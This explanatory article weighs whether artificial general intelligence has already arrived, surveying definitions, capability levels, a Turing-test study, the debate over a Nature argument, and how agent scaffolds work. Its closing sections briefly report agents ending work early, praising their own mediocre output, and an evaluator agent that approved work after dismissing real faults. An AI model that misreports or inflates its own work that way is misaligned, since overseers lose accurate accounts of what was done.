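# Whether artificial general intelligence has already been reached unnoticed

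## What AGI means and how it could arrive unnoticed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, artificial intelligence (AI) that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one kind of task, such as playing chess or translating text. Researchers have used the term AGI for a goal for about twenty-five years, but since about 2023 some have applied it to existing systems, chiefly large language models. These programs, which underlie ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word and can then answer questions, write software and work through problems. Whether they count as AGI depends on both what they can do and the definition used, and definitions differ so much that the same system can meet one and fail another.

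### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technologies. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can do the work of people in nearly any industrial or military operation. But the phrase spread from a later source. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Ben Goertzel recalls that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI "in 2002 or so" under the working title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee of his, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's article only some years later. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a paper from Google's laboratory DeepMind by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues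 including Legg, dates the term to 2001.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explained in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the term AGI came from some researchers who felt their field had narrowed to single tasks, such as the chess that IBM's Deep Blue played, and who wanted to return to the older aim of broadly capable machines. The term emphasized breadth more than any particular level of ability. Burnell and colleagues quote a definition from Goertzel and Pennachin's book that includes self-understanding, self-control, and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was built, but no comparison with humans. Goertzel still calls the human level "an arbitrary point". Over the years, most researchers also dropped physical skill from the idea. Mitchell notes that robots kept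 struggling with laundry and doorknobs, and AGI came to mean the ability to do what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

### Four families of definition

The best-known definition today is economic. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a high bar because the systems must outperform people, not just equal them, and must do so with little supervision. One advantage of the definition is that economists already measure the value of work. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a DeepMind paper that compares nine definitions, identifies two problems with it. Some abilities that are part of intelligence have no clear price. Also, a system produces economic value only when people use it, so a machine able to do most jobs might fail the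 definition because law, ethics or custom kept it out of them. OpenAI has since become less specific. *Our principles* (2026), by its chief executive, Sam Altman, repeats the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but doesn't define AGI.

A second family of definitions compares the machine with one person instead of with the labour market. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as a machine that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning both the breadth and the depth of its abilities. They score a machine separately on each of a list of abilities, including reasoning, general knowledge, long-term memory and hearing. The list comes from the theory of cognition behind most modern intelligence tests. They call a machine that meets their definition human-level AI as opposed to "economy-level" AI, because no educated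 adult has the combined know-how of all surgeons, lawyers and engineers, so AGI need not have it either. A machine could therefore meet this definition while being unable to do most jobs, and a machine that did most paid work well could fail it because it could not form lasting memories.

ARC Prize, an organisation that makes puzzle tests for AI, defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", a definition it restates in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The idea goes back to François Chollet, who argued in 2019 that skill by itself is weak evidence of intelligence. As Fletcher and Vu Khan summarise the argument in *Pathways to AGI* (2026), a developer can make a machine skilled at a task with enough data and practice, and learn little about how it would cope with something new. ARC Prize therefore tests systems on unfamiliar games without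 instructions and compares the number of moves they need with the number ordinary people need. On this definition, a machine with the skills of every profession would not be AGI if it needed a thousand examples to learn a new card game.

The oldest and most abstract of the four leaves people out. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, boiled down a collection of experts' definitions to one sentence: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment is anything that answers each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number. In one of their examples the environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses how many heads will show, and a right guess wins the coins. With fair coins it is best to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will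 notice after some rounds and change its guess. Legg and Hutter think that almost any game, puzzle or test fits this mould, and they add up an agent's results over all of them:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is one environment, and $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, which never exceeds 1. $E$ is the infinite set of all environments that keep to this limit and whose probabilities a computer could calculate. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with each extra bit, so an environment with a ten-bit description counts about a thousand times as much as one with a twenty-bit description. The sum, $\Upsilon(\pi)$, is the agent's universal intelligence.

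Some weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter chose this one to build in Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the four numbers just as well and gives 58. The measure also captures generality. Deep Blue collects nearly all the reward available in chess, but chess is a single environment with a small weight, and the machine collects little anywhere else. It scores lower than a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have brought reward so far, because the crude program gains a little in almost every environment.

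Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, looked for a practical substitute and conceded that building a test from the definition "is not straightforward". *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many settings but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor in choosing the weights. The formula is also hard to use for deciding whether AGI has arrived, because it ranks agents on a scale that doesn't mark the human level or the point where general intelligence begins.

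### Levels instead of a threshold

Morris and colleagues responded to this variety with a grid. One axis is performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill. For example, a system's written English is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. The other axis is generality, or how wide a range of tasks the system handles at that standard. To be rated general, a system must reach the standard on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. The examples are theirs, as are the ratings in the last column, which date from September 2023.

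| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
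| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

The grid shows how far apart the popular definitions of AGI are. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford wrote in 2023 that the chatbots of the day were already AGI. Morris and colleagues put that usage at level 1, Legg's own informal definition (a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do) at level 2, and the definition in OpenAI's charter at level 4. Two people could therefore agree about every test result and still disagree about whether a system is AGI, because they require different levels.

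The grid leaves several choices open. Morris and colleagues don't specify what share of tasks a system must pass, though they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to having only two grades of breadth, narrow and general, and propose five. Burnell and colleagues, also at DeepMind, would compare machines with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, rather than with the median skilled adult. That standard is easier to meet in any specialised subject. Most people know no contract law, for example, so a machine could match them while knowing far less than the median contract lawyer.

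### Model, scaffold and system

All these definitions leave it unclear what to test. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant how much the household spent on groceries last month. The *model* is the trained neural network alone. It takes in text and produces text, and since it has no access to the family's bank statement, it can at best explain how to add up the figures. The *scaffold* is the ordinary software around the model, which benchmark makers usually call a harness. It fetches the statement, passes it to the model, runs whatever calculation the model writes, returns the result to the model for another round, and stores a note that this family counts the bakery as groceries. The model and scaffold together make up the *system*, which can answer the question.

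So "can AI keep household accounts?" has two correct answers. In formal testing, too, ARC Prize ran one OpenAI model in two harnesses and published two very different scores. Burnell and colleagues favour judging the whole system, since that is what people use and companies often do not disclose where the model ends and the rest begins. They admit that this choice has drawbacks. It is a little like concluding that a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator, and a history quiz no longer tests memory if the system can look up the answers. To address this, they propose giving the human comparison group the same tools.

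### Three ways AGI could go unnoticed

A model may have a latent ability, meaning one that nobody has drawn out. *Elicitation* is the work of finding the prompts, settings and scaffold that bring out what a model can do, and a *capability overhang* is the stock of ability that nobody has yet elicited or put to use. In a mild case, Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2 as Expert at making pictures but thought it might be only Competent in practice, because most users could not write the prompts that got the best from it. Skilled users could, so the ability was never completely hidden. With a latent AGI, the gap between what the system could do and what people got from it would be much larger. People would discover the AGI by building a better scaffold or writing better prompts, perhaps long after training had ended. There is no settled answer on whether the system should count as AGI before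 then. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the educated-adult definition does not say whether performance that depends on prompting is enough.

AGI could also go unnoticed because a company keeps it secret. Companies test their models before release and may never release some of them, so staff could know of an ability that the public cannot observe. Morris and colleagues hold that demonstrating the required abilities is enough and that the definition should not require release, so on their view an AGI could exist unannounced in a laboratory. An economic definition is hard to apply to an unreleased system, because the system has done no work that anyone could count. Better public tests would not reveal it either. Outsiders would need disclosure, a leak or access to the company's own results, and a company whose contracts depend on the word AGI may have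 reasons to delay using it.

The system may also be in plain view, with millions of users, while people disagree about what to call it. This is closest to the public argument of 2026. Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others current systems still lack essential faculties. Agüera y Arcas told him that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, or even consciousness, and so overlook the generality that is already there. Joscha Bach, another pioneer of the field, replied in effect that a truly general system would learn more from far less text. Both were talking about systems that anyone can try. Further testing could narrow such a dispute, but cannot settle it while the two sides mean different things by AGI.

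### The four positions

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue that language models are already general intelligences, if uneven ones, because a single model can take on an open-ended range of tasks. Others say that a model with tools, memory and control software has reached AGI even if the model alone has not. Hendrycks and colleagues, Bach and Goertzel deny that the systems they examined qualify, because those systems lack abilities such as lasting memory, efficient learning or creativity. A fourth group thinks the question has no definite answer, for different reasons. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist in machines or in people. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that machines gain abilities in so uneven an order that there is no clear point at which they become AGI.

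## The case that language models already have general intelligence

By 2023, some researchers were already claiming that a language model qualifies as AGI by itself, without added tools, memory or other software. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) attributes this claim to Bubeck and colleagues, who reported in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* that OpenAI's model GPT-4 could solve unfamiliar problems in mathematics, programming, medicine and law. Later that year, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig (2023) went further in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, declaring that the most important parts of AGI had arrived.

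### Generality as a scorecard

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig knew that ChatGPT and its rivals invented citations and got simple sums wrong. They compared these models with ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slower and less reliable than later machines. ENIAC still counts as the first general-purpose electronic computer because people could program it to repeat steps and choose between them, so it could do many kinds of calculation. They expect people to look back on the models of 2023 as the first artificial general intelligence, despite their flaws.

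They also argued that general intelligence should be measured on a scorecard with several dimensions rather than by a single pass mark. They listed five on which the models of the day already did well: the range of topics, tasks, languages and kinds of data (text, images, sound), and "instructability", the ability to take on a new task from instructions.

The main argument is instructability, a model's ability to take on new tasks from a user's instructions. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatments, and could do nothing else. Engineers later trained single networks on several tasks at once, but they still chose the tasks in advance and prepared labelled examples for each. A language model can pick up a task from the prompt, the text that a user gives it. One of Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's examples is the "equiantonym", a pair of opposites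 with the same number of letters, such as "give" and "take". Probably no one has ever trained a model to find equiantonyms, yet a user can describe the idea, or show a few examples, and ask for more. In this process, called *in-context learning*, the network stays the same but performs a task that may appear nowhere in its training data. The possible tasks therefore include anything a user can describe, not only those the engineers planned for.

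In 2026 Agüera y Arcas told Musser that a model must absorb a great deal of knowledge about the world, along with grammar, to predict the next word well, even though the task looks as narrow as chess. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. He says there is no clean separation between linguistic ability and reasoning in a language model, whereas in people, brain damage can take away language and leave mathematics, chess and music intact.

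In-context learning is good evidence that these models differ in kind from Deep Blue, but much weaker evidence of how well they perform, which Agüera y Arcas treats as a separate matter. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. In 2023, Morris and colleagues also rated the same chatbots as general, but at the lowest level of performance. Anyone who expects AGI to match people therefore needs evidence of performance as well. Exam results are a common form of this evidence, but Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were wary of them. A person who passes a law exam probably knows a lot of law that the exam left out, whereas developers may have tuned a model to exactly the kinds of question that the exam contains.

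### The argument of Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks

By 2026 there was far more evidence about level, and Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, used it to argue that the answer is yes. The four authors of this comment article in the journal Nature work across philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science at the University of California San Diego. Their argument has five premises and a conclusion:

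1. People have general intelligence, although no exact threshold marks where it begins.
2. General intelligence consists of enough breadth and depth of cognitive ability. Breadth means ability in many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance within them. Clear cases show what counts as enough: people have general intelligence and a pocket calculator lacks it.
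3. General intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every task, likeness to the human mind, or abilities beyond the human.
4. We credit other people with general intelligence because of how they behave, converse and solve problems, without looking inside their heads. The same kind of evidence should count for a machine.
5. Current language models behave in these ways, and the evidence for them is stronger than what we normally ask of a person.
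6. Current language models therefore have general intelligence.

Philosophers debated the article under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Kenny Easwaran identified the first premise as the important step. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some people think even humans lack general intelligence. They call this view coherent but set it aside as too far from most discussion of AI, so their argument has no force against someone who holds it.

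The third premise removes several popular objections. Language models "hallucinate", or state falsehoods with confidence, but people have false memories and cognitive biases and are still considered intelligent. No physicist is also a leading number theorist, so a machine need not master every field. Humans cannot control eight arms independently, as an octopus can, but this does not make them less intelligent. Erika Johnson, who described the article for the university, quotes Chen as saying that the debate "often conflates general intelligence with superintelligence".

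Elisa Freschi objected at Daily Nous that models make different kinds of mistakes from people. Another commenter added that a philosophy professor can usually say where her own answer is weak, while a model's errors are unpredictable. A contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a similar debate on another philosophy blog, granted that it may be unfair to ask one machine to equal every specialist, but objected that no specialist has the machine's memory, data or energy supply. He likened the comparison to claiming that we have achieved flight after firing a projectile from a huge cannon and comparing its path with a bird's.

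These complaints show that the models are unlike people, which Chen and colleagues accept. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) supports them on this point. It predicts that AI will combine superhuman insight with errors few humans would make, sometimes within a single field. Like Legg and Hutter, it defines general intelligence by the range of goals and environments a system can handle, however odd its pattern of strengths. Unpredictable errors matter more for the second premise, because a model that makes them often enough in a field does not perform strongly there, however good its best answers are.

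Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for the fifth premise into three tiers. As Johnson reports them, the first is the Turing-test level, which requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is the expert level, which requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is the superhuman level, which requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues hold that the leading models have met the first two. They do not require the third, because hardly any human would meet it. AI's mathematical proofs later in 2026 are relevant to that third level, however.

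### What the Turing test measured

The evidence for the lowest tier includes an experiment from the same university. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, both of which try to pass as the human. If interrogators cannot reliably pick out the person, the machine passes. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this game with 126 psychology students and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. (Benjamin Bergen is not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the Nature article.)

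Each participant played eight rounds, some as interrogator and some as the human witness. The interrogator held two conversations on a split screen for up to five minutes before giving a verdict. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages. The machine was one of three language models or ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. ELIZA served as a check, because interrogators who were guessing would choose it as the human half the time.

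Two of the models also played with a second set of instructions, a "persona". The basic prompt told the model little more than to convince the interrogator that it was human, along with some background on the game and recent news. The persona prompt added that it was a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who liked internet culture, usually wrote fewer than five words, never ended a sentence with a full stop, and did not pretend to know much about the world. This table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human:

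| Machine | Students | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A rate of 50% would mean that interrogators could not tell the model from the person. With the persona, GPT-4.5 did significantly better than that in both groups, so interrogators picked it as the human more often than the real person. They usually spotted ELIZA, so they were not guessing.

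It is less clear what this result shows about intelligence. The persona raised GPT-4.5's success rate from 36% to 73%, mainly by changing the model's style and hiding its knowledge. Interrogators asked questions about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and made small talk in 61%. Those who picked a witness as the human because it did *not* know something tended to be right. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and only indirectly intelligence. But they deny that stylistic tricks could fully explain the result, since the machine had to seem more human than an actual person in the other window.

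So the experiment supports the first tier, adequate conversation, for conversations of about five minutes. It can't support much more, because the argument's third premise says that intelligence need not be humanlike. By that premise, a model that gave itself away by knowing too much would not have shown a lack of intelligence. The argument therefore has to rest mainly on the second tier. Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus reply to that part of the argument in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, saying that high scores on tests are not the same as general intelligence.

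### Whether the right behaviour is enough

Critics object to the Nature article in two ways. Some accept the models' results but deny that results alone could show *intelligence*. Others allow that the models may be intelligent in some sense but deny that they have AGI as Chen and colleagues define it. The article starts from a common definition, that a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. P.D. Magnus complained in *Turing cycles* (2026) that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that brings to mind the robots of science fiction. It therefore helps to ask separately whether the models are intelligent and whether they have AGI.

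The philosopher Tim Maudlin attacked the link between behaviour and intelligence with a thought experiment that goes back to another philosopher, Ned Block. It describes an imaginary machine, often called Blockhead, with a table that lists every possible conversation up to some length and a sensible reply to each. The machine would converse perfectly just by looking up replies, but nobody would call it intelligent. Any intelligence would belong to the people who wrote the table.

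Such a table could not exist. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) works out its size for conversations of 100 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10,000 choices for each word, so the table needs

$$10{,}000^{100} = (10^{4})^{100} = 10^{400}$$

entries, while the observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. The paper also proposes a measure of intelligence on which the table fails. For a table with $m$ entries of $b$ bits each, the score is

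$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{\log_2 m}{m\,b}$$

On this measure, a system is intelligent if it gets a lot of varied behaviour out of little storage. The numerator is the logarithm of the number of different responses the system can give, and the denominator is the space they take up. For Blockhead, the numerator is about 1,329 and the denominator has more than 400 digits, so the score is practically zero.

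Scott Aaronson drew a similar lesson in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). The lookup table works, but the resources it needs grow exponentially with the conversation's length. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, each extra word makes the table 10,000 times larger. A program that holds long conversations on an ordinary computer must therefore be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

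Maudlin thinks the table's size doesn't matter. He argues that the table shows an unintelligent system *could* produce the right behaviour, which leaves open how big such a system has to be, and that language models prove it can be smaller than the universe. But that last step assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the matter in dispute. The thought experiment does succeed against the definition that Chen and colleagues start from, because Blockhead would meet that definition for every task a person can do at a keyboard. It is a weaker objection to their fourth premise. They treat behaviour as evidence that accumulates, with no single test decisive, and a machine that cannot be built is a poor alternative explanation for a real machine's behaviour.

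Maudlin's other point is harder to answer. Chen and colleagues regard it as an anthropocentric bias to demand more of a machine than of a person. He replies that knowing where a system came from is ordinary evidence. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple in a grocery was grown, but if she knows that many people have been making convincing fake fruit, a glance is no longer enough. In the same way we trust a person's good answers more when we know that she isn't reading them off her phone. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on evidence, shows how this works:

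$$\frac{P(I \mid B)}{P(\text{not } I \mid B)} = \frac{P(B \mid I)}{P(B \mid \text{not } I)} \times \frac{P(I)}{P(\text{not } I)}$$

Here $I$ stands for "the system is intelligent" and $B$ for the behaviour we observe. The left side is the odds that the system is intelligent given the behaviour, the middle fraction measures the strength of the evidence, and the last fraction is the odds before we saw the behaviour. For a person without a phone, $P(B \mid \text{not } I)$ is tiny, since hardly anything except intelligence would produce an hour of good answers. This probability is larger for a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing, because skilled imitation might produce the same answers.

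Maudlin is right that identical behaviour can be weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine than in a person, but it is still evidence. A correct solution to a problem that nobody had solved in writing is stronger evidence than small talk, because it is much harder to explain as imitation. But when another commenter asked Maudlin whether any level of performance would persuade him by itself, he answered "No, of course not". He thinks intelligence also requires a system to reach its answers in a way that resembles ours.

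*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* borrows three levels of description from the neuroscientist David Marr: what problem a system solves, what representations and processes it uses, and what physical parts carry them out. Chen and colleagues require a match with humans only in the problem solved, while Maudlin wants some match in the process. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had rejected demands like his in 2023, calling criticism "prescriptive" if it specifies how a system must be built as well as what it must do. They answered that if a test is not good enough, people should improve the test. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* grants that AI systems may be especially good at gaming tests and that they share none of the biology that lets us interpret an animal's behaviour. But it finds this worry strongest against the claim that behaviour alone could establish *consciousness*,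 whereas Chen and colleagues claim only intelligence.

### Whether a known mechanism rules intelligence out

*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a letter to Nature, takes the objection about origins further. Chen and colleagues compare people and models as if both were black boxes, known only by their outputs. Vannacci calls this symmetry fictitious. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces its behaviour, and we formed the concept of intelligence from that mind. But engineers designed language models and know the principle on which they run, the statistical prediction of the next piece of text. He argues that this principle explains the models' behaviour without appeal to understanding or intelligence, and that establishing AGI would require showing behaviour that the known mechanism cannot fully explain.

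The philosopher Edward Feser (2026) makes a related argument from stage magic in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*. We know that even the best conjuring show only simulates magic, because we know it relies on sleight of hand and illusion. Feser argues that AI programs respond to the physical form of symbols and have no access to their meaning, so better programs can only simulate intelligence more convincingly.

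Leon Bergen told Johnson that researchers have built very capable systems but "do not understand why we were successful", and that they lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. Engineers know how a model was trained but know much less about what the finished network does when it solves a geometry problem, just as a biologist can know that natural selection produced the brain without knowing how the brain does arithmetic. "Predicting the next word" no longer fully describes the training either. One contributor to the debate at Leiter Reports pointed out that developers also let models practise on problems with checkable answers and reinforce the reasoning that leads to correct ones. *Six misconceptions about large language models* counts it as an error to treat next-word prediction as proof that a model has no access to meaning, and reports substantial "functional understanding"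 within limited domains.

It is also hard to see how any machine could meet Vannacci's standard, since a computer's behaviour always follows from its mechanism, yet he says that AGI is possible in principle. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, the same reasoning would seem to imply that people are not intelligent. He can avoid that conclusion by defining human minds as intelligent, but then the distinction between people and machines rests on his definition rather than on what we know about machines. Feser's comparison with magic has a similar problem. Sleight of hand cannot be real magic because magic, by definition, excludes ordinary physical means. The two sides disagree about whether intelligence also excludes them, and Feser defends his answer with a theory of concepts and reasoning that most AI researchers do not share.

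Both objections deny that the models are intelligent, whatever tasks they complete. Neither gives a reason to think that a model will fail at a particular task, so neither shows that the models fall short of AGI as Chen and colleagues define it.

### Autonomy

The remaining disputes concern abilities that people have and models apparently lack. Chen and colleagues concede that models do not form independent goals and that even coding agents typically start work only when a user gives them a task. But they deny that intelligence requires autonomy, and compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, which they treat as a source of accurate answers that speaks only when asked.

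At Daily Nous, Will Conner wrote that this reply was far too quick. He found it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively, and said the comparison with the oracle does not address that idea. A contributor to Leiter Reports argued at greater length that we call a response intelligent relative to some goal, and that a calculator's intelligence derives from its user because the user supplies all its goals. On this argument, general intelligence means coping with new, open-ended situations, where nobody has specified the task and something has to work out what is worth doing. If the user does that, the machine only provides a wide range of abilities to choose from, and the general intelligence belongs to the user.

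Another contributor answered that models which reason step by step already set themselves subgoals and return to them after a dead end. Their lack of larger goals is probably a product choice, since models that developed unpredictable aims while in use would pose a serious safety risk. Researchers have built experimental agents that invent their own goals.

Lack of agency is a weak objection to the claim that language models are intelligent. An adviser who never volunteers an opinion can still be brilliant, and in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, the environment supplies the goal as a reward. Chen and colleagues expressly separate the two ideas, although *Six misconceptions about large language models* accuses people who say that AGI is already here of mistaking competence for agency. The objection is stronger against the claim that models meet Chen and colleagues' definition of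 AGI, because deciding which question to study, or noticing that a project has become pointless, is cognitive work that people do every day. A system that cannot do this work fails at some human tasks, although it may still meet the definition, which requires only "almost all" of them.

### Learning from few examples

A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words that developers use to train a language model. Chen and colleagues reply that learning efficiently is different from being intelligent, because a chess master who took ten years to reach that standard plays as well as one who took a single year. Freschi was not persuaded, because she thinks the gap is so large that children and models must learn in different ways, with the child recognising patterns and the model relying on the sheer volume of text.

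The chess comparison works for skills a system already has, but less well for learning, which is itself a cognitive ability that people use whenever they change jobs. ARC Prize's definition of AGI treats learning as the central ability, so slow learning would disqualify a system. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, it would be one weakness among many strengths.

The objection also treats two kinds of learning as one. Training a model from scratch takes vast amounts of data, but a trained model can learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt, which is what impressed Agüera y Arcas and Norvig. This second kind of learning is a fairer comparison with an adult, who also comes to a new task after years of learning. It has also improved a great deal. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, needed fewer actions than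 the median human in ARC Prize's unfamiliar environments.

### Embodiment

Some critics hold that an intelligent system needs a body. Chen and colleagues argue that this view also reflects bias. People would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and the physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech without being any less intelligent.

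Daniel Story noticed that this reply does not fit the authors' own definition. They define general intelligence by comparison with what humans can do, which includes controlling a body. The alien on the radio might be very intelligent and still lack general intelligence in that sense. The authors could answer that moving one's limbs is not a *cognitive* task, and most researchers leave physical skill out of AGI. That answer would protect the claim about AGI but narrow the definition.

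The law professor and philosopher Brian Leiter gave an example of what a system might miss if it learned only from text. He wrote that models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges, because published opinions give the official legal reasons and often leave out the political or practical ones that influenced the court. Another participant replied that this is ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence. That seems right, but such ignorance would still make a model worse at a judge's work, so it counts against AGI if AGI is defined by the tasks a system can do.

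Conner interprets the objection about bodies more modestly, as the claim that an intelligent system, whether or not it is made of flesh, must receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it. Hawking did this all his life. A model that only answers questions gets no feedback beyond the user's next message, though other software can let it act, see the result and try again.

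## The case that models with scaffolding have crossed the line

Some people who doubt that a model alone is AGI think that a model in a good scaffold already is. They point out that OpenAI's charter describes "systems" that outperform people at work, and that most other definitions also involve completing tasks. A model alone completes few of these tasks because it can only produce text.

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of AI agents, write an agent as a pair:

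$$\mathcal{A} = \langle \mathcal{M}, \mathcal{H} \rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, or several models, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the harness. The model supplies language, reasoning and proposals for what to do next. The harness determines what information reaches the model, which actions it may take, where results are kept and how mistakes are detected. Guo and colleagues therefore treat success, cost and safety as properties of the pair. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise describes a model operating inside a harness rather than a model with extras attached. On this view, whether AGI has been reached should be judged by looking at the model and harness together, not the model alone.

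### What each part of a scaffold does

*Phronix* (2026) calls a model on its own "stateless and stochastic". The model samples each answer afresh and keeps nothing between calls except what the caller puts back into the prompt. Each part of a scaffold makes up for some limitation that results from these two properties.

The central part of the scaffolding is a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If a user asks Codex to find out why a shop's website charges too much for postage, the software sends the model the request and a list of tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as opening the file that calculates postage. The software opens the file, adds its contents to the end of the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until a reply contains no tool request. Without the loop,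 the model would have to propose a correction without the file's contents and would get no information about whether it worked.

Tools let a model perceive and change things outside its prompt. The model writes a request as text, and ordinary software carries it out. The most general tool runs code. When no existing tool fits, the model can write a program, and the computer does the arithmetic exactly, which a model often fails to do without running code.

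Models with scaffolding use notes and files in place of memory. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes Anthropic, the maker of Claude, as writing that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Anthropic's remedy was to have one agent set up a project and later agents each make some progress and leave written notes for the next. Users can add notes too. Interconnects' *Claude Code Hits Different* recommends putting a reminder in a file called CLAUDE.md whenever Claude makes a mistake, and says that this begins to feel like continual learning. However, the network itself has learned nothing, so the lesson is lost if the file disappears.

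The loop makes the prompt longer with every step, but each model has a *context window*, a limit on how much text it can handle in one call. Codex uses compaction to stay within this limit. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents it, then continues the work. Compaction can discard details that matter later. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a safeguard, a complete log outside the context window from which the software can fetch earlier parts. Another option is a reset, in which a fresh agent takes over with a written handover. Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed resets because it tended to wrap up its work early when it seemed to be nearing its limit.

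Separate checks offset the model's poor judgement of its own work. An engineer at Anthropic found that agents confidently praised their own results even when a person could see they were mediocre. It was much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work. The evaluator clicked through the finished application as a user would and sent back a list of faults. Even so, in early runs it found real faults, dismissed them as minor and approved the work. Some checks don't need a model's judgement, because ordinary software can check whether a program runs or passes its tests.

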